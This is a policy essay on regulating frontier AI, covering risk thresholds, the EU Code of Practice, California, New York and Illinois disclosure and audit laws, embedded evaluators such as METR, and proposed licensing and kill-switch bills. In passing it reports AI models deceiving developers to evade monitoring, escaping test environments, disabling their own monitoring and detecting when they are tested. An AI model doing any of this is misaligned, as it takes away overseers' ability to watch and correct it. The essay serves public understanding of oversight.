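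To test the framework, Eisenberg and colleagues mapped it to Colorado's 2024 AI law. The 41 controls they had at that point covered 13 of the 14 requirements they identified. The exception was a duty to disclose discrimination that a system had caused, so they added a general incident-response procedure as the forty-second control. The mapping shows that the list is fairly complete, at least for this law, but not that a company using it would comply, which nobody had independently assessed.

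The larger gap is the lack of a set threshold. Under the fairness-testing control, a company defines its own metrics, so the welfare office that wrongly flags one group twice as often as another could pick a measure by which it treats them equally. Eisenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't measure how much risk each control removes, so a company could complete all 42 and still not know whether its system had become safer. More controls won't fix this, and many already exist. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?* lists 831 measures from 13 frameworks.

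### What nobody can measure yet

Part of the difficulty is scientific. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares industries that have numerical risk limits with the most capable AI models, which lack such limits. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

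Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, like the one on biological and chemical weapons that led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Some laws use a third kind of threshold, based on the computing power used in training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure but the least informative about harm. Capability is a better guide to harm, but harm also depends on who can use the model, what they want and what defences they face.

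Ziosi and colleagues list several things that developers can't yet measure well:

- How a test result translates into harm in the world, where tasks are messier and many people and systems interact.
- The probability of events with no history, such as people losing control of an AI system.
- Harm to fundamental rights, which may not fit on a scale of severity and likelihood at all.
- How well safeguards work, since many are too new to have a record.
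- The total risk of a model whose separate dangers range from fraud to weapons.

*Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, written in the GPT-4 era by a member of the European working group on AI standards, explains one reason methods from other industries don't transfer easily to AI. Carmakers rate each electronic part by how bad an accident would be, how likely a failure is to cause one, and how easily the driver could avoid it, so brakes need stricter safeguards than a warning sign. Engineers can't divide a large language model into parts that fail separately, and nobody has a complete list of what it can do.

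Some developers measure only how much risk a new model adds to what already exists, not its absolute risk. This is reasonable for one release, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can grow unnoticed over many. If each of ten successive models adds 10% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but the tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point. A fixed baseline would reveal the increase, but the developers haven't agreed on one.

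Because of these gaps, a regulator can't yet demand proof that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a billion. It can still require a company to say in advance which test result would stop a release, and to leave a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.

### Who writes the details

Legislators rarely write test protocols themselves. Under co-regulation, private bodies write or check the detailed rules and the state enforces them.

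CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are the main bodies writing standards for high-risk systems. Since following their standards will usually be the easiest way to comply, the engineers on their committees may decide how much glare a camera must cope with. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect these engineers to have significant influence over which risks count as acceptable. They also found a circularity in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which tied risk management to the "state of the art", including as reflected in standards, without making clear whether standards would follow the state of the art or determine it. The final Act dropped that mention of standards and keeps only a general reference to the state of the art.

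The details for general-purpose models are in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaigners. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code as a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and have to find their own way to show it. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined to sign as of January 2026.

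The safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk and closely matches the five decisions. Signatories must examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They describe how each could lead to harm, set measurable criteria for acceptable risk, test the model, and release it only if every risk is acceptable. They must generally also involve outside evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or their model is about as safe as one that has already complied.

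The company still chooses its own level of acceptable risk, a decision Levy and Perl would give to a public authority. Setting the level in advance makes it harder to change after a disappointing test, but doesn't stop a company from setting it too high.

Independent industry self-regulation gives the state a smaller role. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) argues that accountability needs standards, transparency, independent evaluation, and a way to judge whether companies keep their promises. It cites financial reporting, advertising and privacy as fields where such arrangements work alongside the law. BBB National Programs runs such schemes, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The distinction between voluntary review and accountability is still useful, because a company that shows its model to a government for a few weeks hasn't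 agreed to meet any standard. But a self-regulatory body has little power over a company that refuses to join, unless a public agency backs the body.

A more ambitious proposal, associated with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a market of licensed private regulators. A government would set the outcomes, such as a maximum failure rate, and license several private firms to achieve them. Each AI developer would have to buy supervision from one of these firms, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would withdraw the licence of any firm whose clients missed the targets. The scheme therefore depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes. The government could count failed braking manoeuvres, but for a catastrophe that should never happen, it would have no failures to count until it was too late.

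### The case for and against co-regulation

Supporters say private bodies can work faster than legislatures and know more about the technology. The evidence on speed is mixed. The experts finished the Code about eight months after their first draft, only about two months late. But the technical standards for high-risk systems were so late that the delay became one of the reasons for postponing the law. Committees that work by consensus can be slow, and a company that dislikes a coming rule has little reason to speed them up.

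The argument from expertise is stronger. People who build braking systems know that low sun causes trouble, and people who train language models know how a model might detect that it is being tested. A government can hire some of these people, but it has to compete with the companies for them.

The main objection is that those experts mostly work for the companies that must follow the rules. A large developer can afford to send people to meetings for years, but a patients' group usually can't. The resulting standard may require whatever the developers already do. Licensed private regulators have a similar problem, since a developer that can choose its regulator may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities whose issuers were paying them.

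Defenders of co-regulation can reply that industry influences ordinary legislation too. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's criticism that lobbying produced broad exceptions to the AI Act's high-risk category. Elected politicians wrote those exceptions. Governments can also reduce industry's influence by paying for consumer groups to take part, publishing drafts and objections, and rejecting standards that are too weak. A public agency could assign private regulators to developers and rotate them. This would remove the regulators' incentive to please their clients, but also much of the competition that the proposal relies on.

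These safeguards work best when the private body has a narrow job. A committee may be the right group to decide how to simulate glare on a camera, because a mistake there is technical and other engineers can find it. How many pedestrians a braking system may miss is a different kind of decision, and the people who sell the system should not make it.

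## Disclosure, incident reports and audits

An authority that sets a limit on failures needs to know whether developers stay within it. Companies rarely disclose test results, near misses or the behaviour of models that only staff use unless required to. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose such information. Between them, the laws rely on published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection and, in Illinois alone, audits. Some developers also let outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives outsiders their closest view but depends on the company's consent.

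### Three state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), served as a model for the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Long passages are identical, so the differences are easy to find.

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Most duties fall on a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.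 The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The laws therefore don't cover harms such as those from biased software in a welfare office.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
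| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if someone may soon die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
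| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than a day, and one with revenue of $50 billion does so in about ten minutes. New York's legislature originally allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but an amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines for several violations can add up, and a lawsuit by a state is embarrassing, but a company might still lose less by paying the fines than by disclosing a serious problem.

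Only a state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, but California does not, and it lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

Only California's penalties were available during 2026. The state's first summary of incident reports, due in January 2027, will be anonymized and aggregated, so the public will learn little from it about how any one developer behaved.

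The definition of a frontier model may also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can build very powerful models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators expected this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027. New York and Illinois ask their agencies to recommend changes in their annual reports.

### The federal effort to override state laws

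Developers complain that they may have to follow 50 different sets of rules, and the Trump administration wants a single federal approach. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the National Law Review, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act days later. Illinois enacted its law the following July.

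A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Overriding one takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter for models built for the armed forces.

The complaint about 50 sets of rules has some merit, though the first three states' rules are very similar. To avoid duplication, all three states can accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if its incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as their own. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least equivalent to the state's.

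### Published safety frameworks

Each law requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply above those thresholds, the security of model weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

Anyone can read the framework, and the developer must comply with it. This improves on the Seoul commitments because an Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that ignores its own rules. But the company still writes those rules, and none of the laws sets a minimum level of safety. A framework that promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" is almost impossible to breach. New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while the California and Illinois laws require them only to describe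 how they "approach" it. A court could use New York's wording to reject a vague framework.

A developer can also change the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that replaced a promise to pause training, as Anthropic did in February 2026, would therefore have to explain the change publicly but wouldn't need anyone's approval.

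A large developer must publish a second document with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It may publish this on the day of release, which leaves nobody outside the company any time to object beforehand. It doesn't have to publish one for a model it uses only internally, even if that model is more dangerous than any on sale. Instead, it sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments for such models, normally every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, but New York's office must agree to any alternative.

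All three laws let developers black out material in published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the full version for five years, which at least preserves the evidence for a later investigation. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

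### Incident reports

Unlike a framework, which describes what a company intends to do, an incident report is a notice to the state that something has already gone wrong. It includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, and a short, plain description. Officials review the report and may share it with other parts of government, but it is exempt from public-records requests.

The main weakness is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers only four kinds of event:

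- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

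If a foreign spy copies a developer's weights and nobody has been hurt yet, the theft is not reportable on the ground of injury, even though a warning would help most at that point. The same gap affects the incidents of 2026 in which models from several developers reached systems outside their test environments. Such an event is reportable only if someone was injured, the harm was catastrophic, or the model's deception meets the fourth description.

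The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe an incident has happened. If an engineer finds logs on Monday morning with clear signs that a model disabled its own monitoring, the report is due in those two states on Thursday morning. In California, the company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigation finished two weeks later, and then take another 15 days to report it.

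A shorter deadline can make a report less complete, since the company may not yet know what happened. All three laws therefore let developers amend their reports. A larger problem is that a company with poor monitoring finds fewer incidents to report, so a year without reports could mean that a developer is safe or that it is missing incidents.

None of these laws lets the agencies respond to what they learn by ordering a repair or taking a model off the market. But New York's office can write further rules, and the Act suggests that these might require more information after an incident.

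### Whistleblower protection

Managers decide whether to send an incident report. Whistleblower protection is for employees who think the managers have decided wrongly.

SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. The employer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to prevent them from reporting.

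The court rules favour the employee. A dismissed whistleblower has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The judge can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

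Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the reporting employee every month, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. California's SB 53 contains the same duty in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an Illinois improvement on California's approach. Illinois does add its emergency agency to the authorities an employee may approach. Its new law lacks California's rules on proof and legal fees, and leaves these matters to the state's general whistleblower law.

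New York's amended Act has no whistleblower section at all, so staff there have to rely on general employment law.

Whistleblower protection can bring out information that disclosure forms don't cover, such as the internal warnings that OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed. Under SB 53, an employee who had given such a warning could now go to California's Attorney General, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the law. Many worrying events fall well short of the law's 50-casualty threshold. A sales engineer who comes across a falsified test result isn't a covered employee and would have to rely on older laws for protection. SB 53 also doesn't protect someone who tells a journalist. If only five people knew about a problem, the company could soon work out who reported it anonymously.

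### The Illinois audit

In an audit, someone from outside the company checks its records on a fixed schedule, so the check doesn't depend on a manager's honesty or an employee's courage. The Illinois law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement.

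The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of documents the developer published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises, keep them confidential, and take no notes or copies. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements, where it has departed from them and why, and how good its internal controls are. The report must also describe the method used and name the people involved, and the lead auditor signs it.

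Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the same redactions. This is odd, because the law also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests. Legislators could therefore give the Attorney General the full text without exposing it to competitors.

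The audit covers compliance with the law's requirements on frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework. An auditor can find that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. If the developer promised only an easy test and ran it, the audit may be entirely favourable, because the law sets no criteria that would show the test was too easy. The auditor can recommend improvements but can't require them.

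### New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City already requires audits of a different kind of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

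The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Each employer decides for itself whether its software does this, and doesn't have to disclose its decision. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether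 the employer is ignoring the law or isn't covered by it.

Nearly all the posted audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but the researchers suggest that the pattern may arise because employers can decide whether the law covers their software. An employer with an embarrassing result has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

The state comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. The department checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The staff also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department.

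It isn't surprising that so few people complained. A law that relies on complaints depends on people knowing they have grounds to complain, but rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, and the notice that would have told them is one of the documents employers weren't posting.

Illinois has avoided the worst of these problems. Its law covers companies based on their revenue and computing power, so developers have less room to claim that it doesn't apply to them. Large developers must register with the state from 2027, and the state will publish the list. Once the audits are due, a journalist could quickly find missing reports by checking the listed companies' websites. Illinois will also charge developers for the cost of administering the law, which should help to pay for staff. But only the Attorney General can act on a missing report, and the power to fine employers did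 not prevent these problems in New York City.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In both places the company chooses its auditor and pays it. Illinois bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a favorable report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor whose largest client is a frontier developer therefore has a financial reason to avoid a critical report.

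More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its conditions would suit auditors equally well. A developer should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or do other significant business with it. The evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. The letter also asks each company to admit several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. This would make it harder for a company to get a favourable report by choosing a sympathetic evaluator.

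The ban on other business goes beyond what the Illinois law clearly requires. A consultancy that earns $20 million a year advising a developer has a reason to be lenient in a $1 million audit of that developer, even if it owns no shares in the company.

The developer still picks its auditor, as it would pick its regulator in a market of licensed private regulators. Here too, a public agency could make the assignment, and it could pay the auditors from a levy on developers. New York and Illinois already divide their administrative costs among large developers, so they would not need a new way to collect the money. Some expertise would be lost, because a developer may know better than a small state office who can competently examine its models. As a compromise, the regulator could approve a list of auditors, let the developer choose from it, and limit how many years in a row it can choose the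 same one.

### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works in a company's building can see what staff say to one another and what their tools record, in addition to the prepared documents that an annual visitor sees. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company supplied equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

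According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so evaluators can read it and publish their conclusions. METR publishes its own assessments. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that the company can't veto them, but Anthropic kept the right to require redactions.

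In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that its earlier work was an audit or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". The value of the new access depends on whether it allows METR to provide them.

A review that METR published in the same month shows what an evaluator can do with less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use that power or its right to redact. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples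 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The next assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

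Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing details that would help competitors speed up their own research could increase the danger METR was there to measure. But readers then have to take METR's word for a conclusion that METR itself holds with considerable uncertainty.

METR reported what it found with the access in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's policy contains an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

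The disagreement was partly about the size of the speed-up, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares across the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more, a correction that no one could have made from the public version alone.

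Five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede METR's point about July. It was still up to Anthropic to decide what to do next, because METR could only publish its view.

Anthropic has likened its embedded evaluators, who work for METR, to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but lack the examiners' authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, and their agency can restrict its business, whereas METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. They may also come to see things as Anthropic does after working there for months. Unlike METR, the EU's AI Office can legally demand information from an unwilling developer.

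OpenAI followed in November with a similar scheme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter a great deal if the finding concerned a model about to go on sale.

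Using four assessors comes closer to the variety that the open letter asks for. METR now works inside both companies, so its staff may notice when one developer neglects a precaution that the other takes, though confidentiality may prevent them from saying so. But because two of the largest developers rely on the same small organisation, a mistake in its methods could go unnoticed at both. EconoTimes, citing TechCrunch, quotes a related point from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. She said that access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat. Redaction makes tests harder to repeat. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, under the same duty of confidence, see the redacted evidence and publish whether it reaches the same conclusion.

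## Approval before release and orders to stop

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can criticise a model in public, but they can't delay its release. A licensing system would give a public authority that power, because selling a model without permission would be illegal. A stop order lets an authority restrict or shut down a model already in use. The United States has no general law establishing either one for frontier models, though members of Congress have proposed several. In June 2026 the government improvised a stop order using its powers over exports.

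### How a licence would work

A legislature first has to decide which models need a licence. The three state laws on frontier models use computing power, which a developer can estimate before training but which is a poor guide to danger. The Secure AI Act, a Senate bill of July 2026, uses capability. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), it covers any model that does well, or could after modification, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Capability tracks danger more closely, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is covered. A licensing law could combine the two, using computing power to decide which models a developer must submit for testing and the test results to decide which need a licence.

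The developer would then submit evidence, including test results, some from attacks by outsiders, and descriptions of its safeguards, its security for the model weights, and its plan for noticing and stopping misuse. The authority would also need the model so that it could repeat the tests. Under the Secure AI Act, developers would hand over the weights, the configuration files and the software needed to run them. That would let officials check a developer's claims, but it would also create another copy of the weights that spies could steal.

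Officials could refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions. For example, they might restrict a model that is good at finding software flaws to vetted security teams for three months, much as Anthropic chose to do with Mythos in spring 2026. They might also forbid the developer to publish the weights, or require it to report misuse every month.

The licence also has to state the grounds for withdrawal, such as a failed retest or an incident the developer concealed. In an emergency the authority would suspend the licence immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, since a hearing could take months. The developer would need a right to appeal to a court, because otherwise an official with a grudge could close its business.

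### Who has to prove what

Suppose the law allows a chatbot to give usable help with a biological weapon in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts by skilled attackers. Testers make 3,000 independent attempts and the chatbot refuses every time. That result supports a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. If the developer has to prove safety, the model stays off the market until testers have made about 27,000 more attempts without a failure. But the model can go on sale now if the regulator has to prove danger, because the regulator has no failures to show a court.

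The burden of proof also affects how thoroughly models are tested for danger. A developer that may sell its model until somebody proves it dangerous has little reason to run a test the model might fail. If the developer needs a licence first, missing evidence counts against it, so it has a reason to run the test. The developer is also the party that already has the model, logs and staff needed for testing.

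Licensing will keep some safe models off the market, while a system that waits for proof of danger will let some dangerous ones through. Which mistake is worse depends on whether the developer can reverse a release. A company can switch off a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so the case for prior approval is much stronger for models with downloadable weights.

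Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so a law that demanded proof would amount to a ban. A workable licensing law therefore has to specify what evidence is sufficient, and legislators have to admit that some risk remains.

### The comparison with medicines

American medicines law changed the burden of proof in 1962. Two years earlier, a company had applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. At the time, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, couldn't have proved that the drug was dangerous, but she kept returning the application as incomplete. By the end of 1961, doctors in Europe and Australia had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. The next year Congress required the FDA's explicit approval for every new drug, and required manufacturers to show that a drug is effective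 as well as safe.

A drug company needs clearance before it first tests a new drug on people. It then runs larger and larger trials and submits the results to the FDA, which can approve the drug for a particular condition, require warnings or further studies, and withdraw approval if new evidence turns up. Most of this would transfer to AI, but the two cases differ in four ways.

Unlike a drug, an AI model can change after approval, as developers retrain it, connect it to new tools and change its instructions. If a company updated its model every two weeks and each update needed a 45-day review, three or four updates would be under review at any time. The FDA has faced this problem with AI in medical devices, and it lets manufacturers seek approval for a plan of future changes along with the device. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. A licence for a frontier model could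 work the same way, but only for changes that the developer can describe in advance.

A general-purpose model also has no single intended use. It may write code for one customer and draft a will for another, so officials can't weigh its risks against its benefits the way the FDA weighs a cancer drug's side effects against the months of life it adds. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they make that decision for a particular patient. The best approach is probably to make licensing depend only on a short list of severe dangers and leave models' ordinary usefulness to the market.

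People also attack AI models to get around their safety features, a problem medicines don't have. Patients in a good drug trial resemble later patients, but attackers invent methods that testers never tried, so approval of an AI model goes out of date sooner. A patient who accepts a drug's risks is also usually the person who bears them, while the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model used to carry it out. Since those victims had no chance to refuse the risk, this difference is an argument for stricter approval than medicines have.

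### The bills in Congress

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed two schemes. One, the Secure AI Act (S.5061), would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model at least 21 days before release. The agency would offer guidance, which the developer could ignore. After seven days' notice, a developer that refused access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available without guidance from the agency's testing. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency hasn't finished testing after 21 days. The developer could presumably release the model anyway, since release doesn't depend on the testing.

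Warner's later proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would need safety plans and would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. As reported, the access requirement is weaker than a requirement to obtain approval, but the board would have binding standards against which to judge a model.

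On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said the bill would give the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, stressed the race with China, and warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies approaching enormous stock-market flotations would put safety ahead of their share price.

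Cruz's worry about concentrated authority is reasonable, but judges could review a board's decisions without replacing the board. A court alone would struggle to test a model in 45 days.

John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch". Under his bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, the developer, not the government, would decide when to use the switch, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill would therefore ensure that a model could be shut down, but the developer could still choose to keep it running.

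Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked Kennedy's request for unanimous consent on 16 September. Paul said Congress should understand the technology first, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay. The next day Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite" among Republican senators to do anything.

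A narrower definition would answer Paul's point about prescriptions. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers only companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million whose models meet a computing threshold. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that these companies would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* includes an endorsement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who argues that developers with reliable shutdown controls will release products faster because customers will trust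 them. He may be right, but the argument evidently hasn't persuaded the Senate yet.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make testing compulsory for advanced AI. The Secretary of Energy would set up an evaluation programme, and a developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the tests, which include classified evaluations, independent assessments and attacks at least as strong as real-world jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The Department of Energy would also draw up options for extreme cases, up to nationalisation. But developers would only have to take part in the tests, so one that cooperated fully could release its system without anyone's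 approval, even after an alarming report.

Hawley introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

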